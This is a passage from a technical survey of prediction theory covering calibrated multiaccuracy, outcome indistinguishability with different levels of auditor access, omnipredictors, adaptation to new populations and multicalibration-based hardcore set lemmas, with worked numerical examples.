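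The problem arises only for cases that recur often. If each case is very rare, fixing its prediction is harmless because the random choices average out over many cases. If a case is very common, the sample gives a good direct estimate of its probability. Many cases are too common for averaging to work but too rare for a good direct estimate. Noarov and Roth therefore compute a range of plausible probabilities for each case, which is narrower the more often the case appears in the sample, and allow random predictions only in or near that range. Fixing the choices then does little harm, and the resulting deterministic predictor still needs only about 1/ε³ examples.

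### Calibrated multiaccuracy

The predictor in the table of borrowers is multiaccurate and calibrated overall but not multicalibrated. Theorists call this combination calibrated multiaccuracy. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that it can replace multicalibration in several applications, including constructing the largest guaranteed hardcore sets.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) explain in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that the two requirements favour different kinds of predictor. Checking calibration at a predicted value requires many cases with that prediction, which favours a predictor that uses few values. Multiaccuracy requires predictions fine enough to follow the relationship between the outcome and each test. They proved that, even with a single test whose weight is one numerical feature, no method that produces a deterministic predictor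 can guarantee an error below about n^(−2/5) from n examples. Guaranteeing an error of ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε^(5/2) examples.

Lu and colleagues reached this rate with a randomized predictor. Their algorithm learns a finely graded score and then rounds it to one of about m values. Rounding every score to the nearest value leads to the same trade-off as in daily forecasting. The best m is then about n^(1/3), and the error is about n^(−1/3), which is no better than for multicalibration.

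They therefore round at random in a way that preserves the average. If the permitted values include 0.5 and 0.6, a score of 0.53 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. This leaves multiaccuracy unchanged. It can affect calibration, because the cases that receive 0.6 include some with lower scores, whose outcomes occur less than 60 percent of the time, and some with higher scores, whose outcomes occur more often. Lu and colleagues space the permitted values so that these two errors nearly cancel. Rounding then adds an error of only about 1/m² instead of 1/m, so the best m falls to about n^(1/5) and the total error to about n^(−2/5).

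This method doesn't work for a deterministic predictor, and Lu and colleagues proved that learning one requires more data. The table gives the number of examples needed when the number of tests grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Condition | Examples needed | At ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy alone | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
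| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, either kind of predictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

The reduction in examples disappears for very large classes of tests. Once the logarithm of the number of tests reaches about 1/ε, calibrated multiaccuracy also needs about 1/ε³ examples, with or without randomization.

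## Outcome indistinguishability and access to the predictor, from 2020

Multicalibration tests use a person's group, prediction and outcome. An auditor with more access could also get predictions for people who are not in the records, or read the predictor's program. In 2020 Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona made this access part of the definition of a test.

### Four levels of access

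As before, let y be the real outcome of a case x, and let ỹ be an outcome drawn with the predicted probability p(x). Let A be a test that outputs 0 or 1, and write A(x, y; p) to show that it may also use the predictor in some way. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

| Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1] | ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years under some treatment. The board receives patients' files containing either the real outcomes or outcomes that a computer drew using the program's predictions. The program passes if the board can't tell which it received. The board may have one of four levels of access to the program.

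1. With no access, it sees only the files, including the outcomes.
2. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
3. With query access, which theorists call oracle access, it can ask for a prediction on any patient, real or invented. It might ask about the same patient with a smaller tumour.
4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

Each level includes the ones before it, because a test can ignore information and a board that has the code can run it.

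Queries add power only if they depend on the patient in the file. Suppose the board has to ask all its questions before it sees any files and may keep only ten bits of notes, so that there are 1,024 possible sets of notes. Writing each set into a copy of the board's test gives 1,024 sample-access tests, one of which is the test the board will run. A predictor that passes all of them therefore passes the board's test.

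### Translating groups into tests and back

The first two levels are multiaccuracy and multicalibration in another form. Each group corresponds to a test that outputs 1 if the case belongs to the group and the outcome occurs, and 0 otherwise. The test's advantage is the group's share of the population times the gap between its average prediction and its observed rate. A gap of 0.2 in a tenth of the population gives an advantage of 0.02. Keeping the gap below α in every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population therefore requires a tolerance of αγ.

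In the other direction, each test defines two groups: the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome occurs, and the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome does not occur. For example, a test that outputs 1 for non-smokers who survive and smokers who die defines the groups of non-smokers and smokers. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the gaps in its two groups, so multiaccuracy with tolerance ε/2 is enough to pass the test with tolerance ε.

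With sample access, a test can also use the prediction. In the earlier table of 200 borrowers, the test "in A and repaid" outputs 1 for a quarter of borrowers, whether the outcomes are real or come from the predictor. The test "in A, received 0.3 and repaid" outputs 1 for 10 of the 200 borrowers when the outcomes are real, but for 15 on average when they come from the predictor. Its advantage of 0.025 reveals the fault that multiaccuracy misses.

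If the predictor uses m different values, each group translates into m tests, and each test into 2m groups. Multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 implies sample-access indistinguishability with tolerance ε. The reverse implication requires indistinguishability with a much stricter tolerance of α²γ/m, which is 0.0001 when m is 10 and α and γ are both 0.1. Deciding whether a case belongs to one of these groups takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test, so restricting the tests to fast ones also restricts the groups to those whose membership is fast to decide.

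### What each level costs

A version of the algorithm from the regularity lemma builds a passing predictor at every level. It starts by predicting 1/2 everywhere. While some test has an advantage Δ greater than ε, it moves each prediction by half of Δ in the direction of the test's weight. The mean squared distance to the true probabilities starts at no more than 1/4 and falls by at least ¾ε² with each correction, so there are at most 1/(3ε²) corrections. This limit doesn't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are, and for ε = 0.1 it is 33 corrections.

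Dwork and colleagues let the tests query the current version of the predictor, which resolves the apparent circularity of needing the finished predictor in order to build it. If the current version passes, it is the finished predictor, and if it fails, the algorithm makes a correction that brings it closer to the truth.

The levels differ in how much each correction adds to the predictor's size. Suppose every test is a circuit of at most s operations. With sample access, a correction adds two copies of the failed test, one for each possible outcome, and a little arithmetic. The test also uses the current prediction for x, which the circuit has already computed. The total size is O(s/ε²), or about 100,000 operations for tests of 1,000 operations and ε = 0.1.

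With query access, the failed test queries the current predictor on other cases, so the new circuit needs a separate copy of that predictor for each query. If tests make up to q queries, each correction can multiply the circuit's size by about 2q + 1. For ten queries this factor is 21, and 33 corrections can multiply the size by about 4 × 10⁴³.

With code access, a test can perform long calculations on the text of the program, so the test may be much larger than the program. If each correction squares the predictor's size, a program of 1,000 operations grows to 10³⁰⁷² operations after ten corrections. The final predictor still passes tests larger than itself, as the later supersimulators do. The predictor can be far smaller if the tests grow more slowly than the program. If test size grows as the square root of the program's length, for instance, a predictor of about s/ε⁴ operations is enough.

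| Access | Equivalent condition | Size of predictor that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Predictions on sampled cases | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| q queries on any cases | | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code, with polynomial-size tests | | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

### Checking hard answers with easier ones

Dwork and colleagues also proved that query access can require a very large predictor if counting cliques is hard. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Checking every set of k points in a network of n points takes about nᵏ steps. Faster methods exist, but the exponent in their running time still grows in proportion to k.

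Counting cliques of size k is much easier for anyone who can find out the number of smaller cliques. For each point, they can count the cliques of size k − 1 among its neighbours, then add these counts over all points and divide by k. The division is needed because the sum includes every clique of size k once for each of its members. In a network of four points that are all linked, for example, each point's three neighbours form one triangle, so the total is 4, and dividing by 4 gives the single clique of size four.

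The proof uses this to design a population of cases and a set of tests.

1. Divide the cases into m equally common kinds. The first kind asks about triangles, the second about cliques of size four, and so on. To make the questions yes-or-no, each one picks a random subset of the binary digits of the count and asks whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Nature's outcome is always the correct answer.
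2. The first test counts triangles itself and outputs 1 if the outcome is correct. A predictor that often gets triangles wrong fails this test.
3. The second test checks outcomes about cliques of size four. It asks the predictor about the triangles among each point's neighbours and adds up the answers.
4. Each later test checks one kind of question in the same way, using the predictor's answers to the kind before.

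A predictor might be right about most networks but wrong about exactly those that the next test relies on. The tests avoid this problem with a method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018. It recovers the count for any network from answers about random-looking ones, as long as fewer than about a quarter of those answers are wrong, so errors do not build up along the chain. With a tolerance of 1/(100m), if a predictor passes every test, its predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, must be right on at least 94 percent of the questions of each kind.

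Every test runs in about n³ steps. If counting cliques of size k takes at least n^(αk) steps for some constant α, then no predictor much faster than this can pass. The exponent of the predictor's running time must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, while the general algorithm guarantees a predictor whose exponent grows as 1/ε². In this population, passing is very informative about a predictor that uses more computation than its tests, because the tests certify answers that the tester could not have computed.

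Sample access cannot achieve this. Some predictor of size O(s/ε²) always passes sample-access tests, and under the same assumption it is too small to count the larger cliques. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query them instead of seeing only past predictions. The theorem supports this conclusion in principle, by showing what queries can reveal. In practice, an auditor also needs a way to derive hard answers from easier ones, and no known rule derives a patient's chance of survival, for example, from the chances of patients with simpler cases.

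### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The usual reason for believing that cliques are hard to count was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. An algorithm that could find cliques of size k with an exponent growing more slowly than k would contradict this. A similar hypothesis about counting solutions supported the belief that counting cliques is hard.

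Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that runs in time about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). The algorithm also counts the solutions, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, using an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered and that also counts solutions.

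The theorem of Dwork and colleagues is conditional on counting cliques being hard, so it remains valid. The refutation removes the main argument for that assumption, which was that the hypothesis implied it, but does not show that the assumption is false. Counting cliques could be hard even though the hypothesis is false.

As further support, Dwork and colleagues note that a fast enough algorithm for finding cliques would contradict two conjectures, one about k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero, and another about covering a set with as few subsets as possible. Such conjectures may not be much safer. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier about the case k = 3. The note offers many failed attempts as a reason to believe the conjecture, but acknowledges that they are not mathematical evidence.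 It also describes as unfortunate the lack of a theorem like the one for 3-SAT, which shows that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.

Another conjecture is that the best known clique algorithms cannot be improved. These find cliques of size 3k in about n^(ωk) steps, where n^ω is the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The best known upper bound on ω was about 2.37 until OpenAI published a method with exponent 2.25, one of the results in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). This lowers the conjectured minimum for cliques of size 30 from about n^23.7 to n^22.5. The argument only needs the exponent to grow in proportion to the size of the clique, and it still does.

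The refutation has no direct practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A separate bound never depended on the hypothesis. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. BPP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan found a problem that is as hard as any in PSPACE and has the same kind of chain as clique counting. Dwork and colleagues use it to prove that if BPP ≠ PSPACE, then for some population, no polynomial-time predictor can pass a certain set of polynomial-time tests that can query the predictor.

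Nobody has proved that BPP ≠ PSPACE, but it would follow if some problem in NP had no fast randomized algorithm, because polynomial memory is enough to solve every problem in NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time, so they cast no doubt on this assumption. Whether P = NP was also still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

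This bound is weaker than the one from cliques because the tolerance must shrink as the cases get longer and the outcomes may take exponential time to compute. It still supports the conclusion that passing fast tests that query the predictor can require a predictor that is not fast. Proving this at a fixed tolerance, with outcomes computable in polynomial time, still needs an assumption about cliques or a similar problem.

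### Distinguishers and forecasting tests

The tests in this definition differ from the forecasting tests in Sandroni's theorem, which an ignorant forecaster can pass. A forecaster tries to pass a forecasting test as often as possible. A distinguisher outputs 0 or 1, but neither output means pass or fail. The predictor only has to make the distinguisher output 1 as often as nature does, and making it output 1 more often may be a fault.

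Dwork and colleagues give the example of a test that estimates how often the outcome occurs in each of two groups, then outputs 0 with probability equal to the difference between the rates and 1 otherwise. In the earlier hospital example, 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men developed sepsis, so the test outputs 1 on real data with probability 0.4. If the predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.5, the two groups have the same rate in the simulated data, and the test outputs 1 almost every time. The predictor fails because the test distinguishes real from simulated data with an advantage of about 0.6.

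This rule would be a bad forecasting test because a forecaster who truthfully reported the 80 and 20 percent would usually fail it. Sandroni's theorem assumes that a test accepts the truth under every possible law. A distinguisher doesn't have to meet this requirement, because it compares the predictor only with the nature that actually produced the data.

The sepsis test needs many patients at once, whereas the definition gives each test a single case. At least for tests with query access, the hybrid argument from cryptography shows that a predictor that passes single-case tests with tolerance ε/m also passes tests of the same size on m cases with tolerance ε. Guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.1 on batches of 100 patients requires a single-case tolerance of 0.001, which raises the maximum number of corrections from 33 to about 333,000.

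The definition also works for more than two outcomes. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) point out in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the predictor can give a distribution over outcomes, such as the chances of recovery, disability and death, and the simulation draws an outcome from it.

Learning a passing predictor takes about log(N/(εδ))/ε⁴ examples for N tests and a failure probability of δ, if the algorithm draws new data for each correction. With a million tests, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 190,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. For tests that see only cases and outcomes, Hu and colleagues replaced the logarithm of N with the fat-shattering dimension, which measures how many cases the tests can treat independently. This dimension can be finite even for infinitely many tests, and they proved that the number of examples must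 depend on it.

Hu and colleagues also argue that requiring a predictor to pass a well-chosen class of tests can make better use of limited data than requiring low overall error. A self-driving car's obstacle detector might be wrong only 1 percent of the time, but make all its errors on parked vehicles instead of leaves. Tests that concentrate on large obstacles would reveal this. They would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 for any test to one with 0.1 for both.

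### Wrong models and missing features

Dwork and colleagues point out that, because a passing predictor exists at every level of access, one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose, even with access to the code. If the outcomes depend on a secret cryptographic key, as in earlier examples, a board that asks for the program may find only an instruction to return 1/2, which contains no information about the key. The clique tests do better because they can work out each answer from easier ones, while no efficient test can work out these outcomes.

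This is the reverse of a pseudorandom generator, because a simple random model imitates nature, which may follow complicated deterministic laws. Dwork and colleagues infer that trying to recover the true laws from observations alone is futile, though their clique example shows that efficient tests can sometimes force a predictor close to those laws.

A stricter definition would compare the predictions directly with the true probabilities. Suppose a test outputs 0 with probability |y − p(x)| and 1 otherwise. If every true probability is 0 or 1, the test always outputs 1 when given the true probabilities, so its advantage against a predictor equals the predictor's average distance from them. But a checker who doesn't know whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 cannot calculate that advantage.

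Whether a predictor passes also depends on which features the records contain. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely, but it doesn't determine whether a person will repay a loan. If the records lack the relevant information, even tests with unlimited computing power cannot detect the predictor's error. Collecting another feature may later make the error easy to detect.

In the exclusive-or example, suppose a clinic records only the bit a. The constant prediction of 1/2 equals the true probability given the recorded features, and it passes every test. When the clinic starts to record b as well, a test that outputs 1 if y equals a XOR b has an advantage of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs three corrections, which raise the prediction for cases where the bits differ to 0.75, 0.875 and finally 0.9375, and lower the prediction for the other cases by the same amounts. The test's advantage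 is then 0.0625, so the predictor passes again.

The algorithm can continue from the old predictor each time the clinic adds a feature. Every correction, including those made before the new feature was available, reduces the squared distance to the true probabilities given all the features the clinic will ever record. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm therefore makes at most 33 corrections in total, however many features the clinic adds.

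## Decisions and populations the predictor was not trained for, from 2021

A doctor uses a clinic's predictor to decide what to do, but the tests so far have only compared predictions with outcomes. Whether the doctor benefits from a predictor that passes the tests depends on what else the doctor knows and which alternative decisions the tests cover.

### Acting as though the predictions were true

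Suppose the doctor must decide whether to reserve an intensive-care bed for a patient who may develop sepsis. Reserving the bed incurs a loss of 0.4 whether or not the patient develops sepsis. Not reserving it incurs a loss of 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is v if the probability of sepsis is v. A doctor who treats the predictions as the true probabilities therefore reserves a bed whenever the prediction exceeds 0.4.

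Collina and colleagues prove that calibration justifies acting as if the predictions were true. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the average calibration error, which is the average gap between a prediction and the observed rate among the cases that receive it, is at most ε. Then always taking the action that would be best if the predictions were true gives an average loss at most 2ε higher than that of any other policy based on the predictions alone.

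1. Fix a prediction v and an action, and let q be the actual fraction of these cases that have the outcome. If the action costs ℓ₁ when the outcome occurs and ℓ₀ when it doesn't, its average loss is qℓ₁ + (1 − q)ℓ₀. If the prediction were true, it would be vℓ₁ + (1 − v)ℓ₀. The two differ by at most |q − v|.
2. Averaged over all cases, the real loss of any policy is therefore within ε of its imagined loss, the loss it would have if the predictions were true.
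3. Trusting the predictions gives the smallest imagined loss. Its real loss is at most ε above that, and any other policy's real loss is at most ε below its own imagined loss, so the two real losses differ by at most 2ε in the other policy's favour.

The bound can be nearly exact. If a forecaster predicts a 50.1 percent chance of rain every day and it rains on 48.1 percent of days, ε is 0.02. Someone who trusts the forecast and always guesses rain is wrong 51.9 percent of the time, 3.8 points more often than someone who always guesses dry.

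The theorem doesn't cover a doctor who has information beyond the prediction. In the earlier hospital, 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men developed sepsis, and a prediction of 0.5 for everyone was calibrated. A doctor who trusts it reserves a bed for every patient, which gives an average loss of 0.4. A doctor who reserves beds only for women has an average loss of 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men, or 0.3 overall. No policy based only on the constant prediction can do this, because it must treat all patients alike.

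The argument also assumes that the action leaves the outcome unchanged. Reserving a bed does, but giving antibiotics may prevent the sepsis.

### One predictor for many losses

A doctor with other information needs a predictor that has passed tests using that information. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) showed that one multicalibrated predictor can serve many users with different losses, even if nobody knows those losses during training. For example, the probability that someone has an infectious disease might inform whether they may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home, and mistakes in these two decisions have very different consequences.

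Training a rule for one loss does not solve the problem for other losses. Suppose patients have two measurements, a and b, and the true probability of illness is a/(a + b). A user who should act above a probability of 0.5 needs the rule a > b, while one who should act above 0.8 needs a > 4b. These boundaries have different slopes, so moving the cutoff of the first rule cannot produce the second.

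Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues defined an omnipredictor relative to a class of decision rules and a family of losses. For every loss in the family, some fixed way of turning the predictions into actions must have a loss at most δ higher than that of the best rule in the class. They proved that multicalibration with error α guarantees this with δ = 2αB for convex losses, where B is a bound on how fast the loss changes with the action. A loss is convex if the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses.

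The proof uses the fact that multicalibration makes every rule in the class nearly uncorrelated with the outcome among cases that share a prediction. Varying the action among these cases as the rule does therefore brings almost no benefit. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rule's actions with their average barely increases the expected loss, if at all. That average is a single action for all these cases, and the action chosen from the prediction is at least as good as any other single action.

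*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct argument that also covers non-convex losses. The argument uses an imagined world in which the predictions are true.

1. In that world, acting on the predictions is at least as good as following any rule c, whatever c reads, because the predictions are the true probabilities.
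2. The average loss from acting on the predictions must be within ε of its value in the real world. Calibration guarantees this, as in the trust theorem.
3. The average loss from following c must also be within ε of its real value. This is a multiaccuracy test, whose weight for each case is the difference that the outcome makes to the loss from c's action.
4. In the real world, acting on the predictions therefore loses at most 2ε more than following c.

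For the rule that reserves beds only for women, the outcome affects the loss only for men, so the test in step 3 checks the average prediction for men. If everyone's probability were 0.5, the rule's expected loss would be 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men, an average of 0.45. Its actual average loss is 0.3, so the constant predictor fails the test by 0.15. A predictor that gives women 0.8 and men 0.2 passes, and acting on its predictions leads to the same decisions as the rule.

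If every rule in the class chooses between two actions, the weight in step 3 depends only on which action the rule recommends. Tests on the groups for which each rule recommends each action therefore cover every bounded loss. In this case, calibration and multiaccuracy are enough, without full multicalibration. The same holds for the losses used in linear and logistic regression.

Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration. Suppose the search for a failed test returns functions whose correlation with the errors is at least 0.1. The best bounds known to Gopalan, Hu and colleagues were then about 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and about a million for multicalibration with error 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

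### Cheaper guarantees for known choices

If the user's choices are known in advance, even calibration is a stronger requirement than necessary. Swap regret measures how much a user could gain by replacing one action with another wherever they now take it. A doctor with no swap regret cannot do better by, for example, leaving beds unreserved in all the cases where they now reserve them.

Collina and colleagues show that for a single user, one test per action is enough. Each test checks that the average prediction equals the observed rate among the cases where the predictions recommend that action. Every action's average loss on those cases is then the same as in the imagined world, where the recommended action is best. The same idea applies to conversations between a person and a model.

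For example, suppose half the patients receive a prediction of 0.5 and half receive 0.9, but 70 percent of each half develop sepsis. The predictor isn't calibrated, but its average prediction of 0.7 is correct, and when a bed costs 0.4, the doctor rightly reserves one for everyone. The guarantee holds only for the original costs. If the cost of a bed rises to 0.6, the doctor stops reserving beds for patients given 0.5, and the average cost for each of them is 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would have been with a bed.

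The savings are larger when many outcomes are possible. With ten possible skin diseases and probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible predictions, and full calibration requires checking each one that the predictor uses. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed decision calibration, which covers a set of users. It requires that, for each user's loss and each decision rule that would be best for some user in the set with the same actions, the average loss when outcomes are drawn from the predictions equals the real average loss. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes.

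A user in the set then does at least as well with their own rule as with any other user's. They also know their average loss in advance, which matters to a hospital that can't follow up all its patients. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting neural networks this way improved decisions based on images of skin lesions and everyday objects. They caution that the guarantee holds on average over the population, not for individual decisions, and does not cover rules that use the features directly.

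Omniprediction covers such rules, and recent algorithms achieve it with far less data than multicalibration requires. Gibbs and Tibshirani considered all users with bounded losses who act as if the predictions were correct. Each such loss is a mixture of simple ones, in which a user chooses between two actions at some cutoff, so a guarantee at every cutoff covers all of these users. With n examples, their deterministic predictor gives each user a loss at most about √(d/n) above that of the best predictor in a class, where d measures the richness of the class. This is the best possible rate even for a single loss, so serving every user takes little more data than serving one.

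Noarov and Roth extended this rate to much broader families of losses, again with a deterministic predictor. For classes of moderate size, ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, compared with a million for multicalibration. In an earlier guarantee for deterministic omnipredictors, the number of examples grew as 1/ε¹⁰ for error ε, which gives 10²⁰ at an error of 0.01.

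### Moving to another population

A hospital may also want to use a predictor trained on another hospital's patients to estimate how many of its own patients will develop sepsis, when it has their features but not yet their outcomes. Statisticians usually reweight the first hospital's records to resemble the new patients, a method called propensity scoring, which requires a new calculation for each new hospital. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that averaging a suitable predictor's predictions over the new patients can do as well without retraining.

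Let w(x) be the number of times more common the features x are in the new population than in the old one. Assume that the chance of the outcome given the features is the same in both. Then

E_new[ y − p(x) ] = E_old[ w(x) (y − p(x)) ].

A multiaccuracy test with weight w bounds the right-hand side. If w is in the class of tests and the predictor passes with tolerance α, its average prediction in the new population is off by at most α. If w isn't in the class, the bound grows by the average distance between w and the closest weight in the class.

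The predictor in this example gives women a sepsis risk of 0.8 and men 0.2, and the class of tests includes each sex separately and any weighted combination of the two. Women made up half the patients at the old hospital and make up 90 percent at the new one. Reweighting the old patients to match the new ones gives women a weight of 1.8 and men 0.2, and the class includes this weighting. The average prediction at the new hospital is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and 74 percent of patients there develop sepsis. The constant predictor, which gives everyone 0.5, would be too low by 0.24.

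Suppose that half the women and half the men at the old hospital were elderly. The sepsis rate was 90 percent among elderly women, 70 percent among younger women, 30 percent among elderly men and 10 percent among younger men. Another hospital has equal numbers of men and women, all elderly. The correct weight is 2 for elderly patients and 0 for the rest, and no weight based only on sex can match this. The average prediction is still 0.5, but 60 percent of the patients develop sepsis. The closest weight in the class differs from the correct one by 1 on average, so the bound permits any error. Adding age to the tests would fix this. No test on old data can protect against a change in the disease itself, such as a new infection that doubles everyone's risk, because such a change violates the assumption behind the formula.

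Kim and colleagues tried the method on two US health surveys. Within 15 years, 27.7 percent of adults in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second had died. They trained a standard machine-learning model on the first survey and corrected it with multiaccuracy tests. The corrected model's estimate of the death rate in the second survey was off by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 without the correction and 2.4 for propensity scoring. For people aged 18 to 24, however, the corrected model's estimate was 1.8 points too high, while propensity scoring was almost exactly right.

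Another experiment, which exaggerated the differences between two surveys of voters, showed that the class of tests mattered in practice as well as in the theorem. The predictor was corrected with decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions. It remained accurate when a decision tree also described the shift between populations, but made considerable errors when a smooth logistic formula described it.

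A correct average is not enough for good decisions. In the earlier table of 200 borrowers, the predictor was multiaccurate, and its average of 0.5 would remain correct for a new population containing only group A. But 80 percent of the borrowers in A who receive 0.7 repay, so a bank that lends only above 0.75 would wrongly refuse them. To be calibrated in the new population, the predictor has to pass tests that multiply w by a function of the prediction, as multicalibration requires. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to a new population. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to measures of uncertainty, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people.

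### Strategies outside the class

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example that separates these guarantees. Each case is three fair coin flips, written as bits, and the outcome occurs when the number of 1s is even. The class contains all weighted sums of the bits. No single bit is correlated with the outcome, so no weighted sum is either, and the constant prediction of 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated for the class.

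This prediction remains correct on average under any reweighting in the class. For instance, in a population where the first bit is always 1, the outcome still occurs half the time. Someone who has to guess the outcome from the prediction alone will be right half the time, whichever guess they make. But someone who sees the bits can be right three-quarters of the time by guessing that the outcome occurs exactly when at least two of them are 1. The class doesn't include this strategy because it contains weighted sums of the bits but not comparisons of those sums with a cutoff.

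If the class contained only this strategy, a multicalibrated predictor could give 3/4 when at least two bits are 1 and 1/4 otherwise. Acting on it would match the strategy, but a user who checked whether the number of 1s was even would do better, since they would always be right. Adding the weighted sums to the class would remove that user's advantage. Subtracting 2 from the number of 1s whenever at least two bits are 1 gives 0 when the outcome occurs and 1 when it doesn't. The tests together therefore check the average prediction separately for cases with and without the outcome, and only a predictor that is always right passes them exactly.

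A multicalibrated predictor can also beat every rule in its class. Another of their examples uses two fair bits. The outcome always occurs when only the second bit is 1, never when both are 0, and 1 percent of the time otherwise. The best weighted sum of the bits has an average error of 0.25. A predictor that is multicalibrated closely enough on the two bits must separate the first case from the others, and guesses based on it are wrong only 0.5 percent of the time.

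Protecting users against every possible strategy would require learning the true probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that if predictions differ from the true probabilities by D on average, the most any user can lose by relying on them lies between D²/210 and 2D. Even if the true probabilities vary smoothly with ten features, reducing D to 0.1 can take about 10¹² examples, ignoring constant factors.

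## Multicalibration applied to complexity theory, from 2023

By the 2009 regularity lemma, any function g with values from 0 to 1, however complicated, has a simple simulator h that passes every test in a given class with tolerance ε. Casacuberta and colleagues pointed out that this condition is multiaccuracy, with the tests serving as the groups. They then asked what complexity theory gains from replacing multiaccuracy with multicalibration.

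Under multicalibration, the simulator also passes the tests separately among inputs that receive the same prediction. Grouping inputs by prediction gives about 1/ε pieces, and a circuit that calls about 1/ε² tests can determine which piece an input belongs to. On every piece that is not too small, the tests cannot distinguish g from a coin that lands heads with probability v, the average of g on that piece. Multicalibration algorithms both divide and merge pieces, which avoids the exponential growth in the 2008 proof of the dense model theorem.

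### Hardcore sets without a hardness assumption

Suppose g takes only the values 0 and 1. On a piece where its average is v, every test f satisfies

E[ f(x) (g(x) − v) ] = v(1 − v) × (average of f on the 1s − average of f on the 0s).

If the left side is at most ε, no test can distinguish the piece's 1s from its 0s with an advantage above ε/(v(1 − v)). We can then build a hardcore set from all the piece's inputs with the rarer value and an equal number of its other inputs, chosen at random. This set contains a fraction 2b of the piece, where b is the smaller of v and 1 − v. It is hardcore because a circuit in the class can guess g correctly on at most about a fraction ½ + ε/(2v(1 − v)) of the set.

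This argument works for any g, whereas Impagliazzo's lemma requires g to be hard to compute. If g is easy to compute, its average is close to 0 or 1 on most pieces, and the hardcore sets are small.

For example, suppose the partition has two pieces of equal size, on which g averages 0.1 and 0.4, and let ε be 0.001.

| | First piece | Second piece | Whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of g | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
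| Error rate of always answering 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Fraction of inputs in the hardcore set | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Highest success rate on the hardcore set | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.503 |

Together, the two hardcore sets contain half of all inputs. Holenstein's optimal bound follows from comparing this fraction with the error rate of a simple circuit. The circuit finds the piece containing the input and outputs the more common answer there. Here that answer is always 0, and the circuit is wrong on a quarter of inputs. In general, its error rate is the average of b over the pieces. If g is δ-hard for circuits of this size, that average must be at least δ, so the combined hardcore set contains at least a fraction 2δ of the domain. The full proof also discards pieces that are very small or nearly constant, with little loss.

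The 2009 proof lost a factor of two because it included each input x in the set with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. In the first piece, these probabilities are 0.9 for the 1s and 0.1 for the 0s, so they average 0.18. In the second piece, they are 0.6 and 0.4 and average 0.48. The set would therefore contain only a third of all inputs. Because h is constant on each piece, one can scale up the probabilities there until the largest is 1 without changing the balance between 1s and 0s. Dividing by 0.9 in the first piece and 0.6 in the second raises the averages to 0.2 and 0.8.

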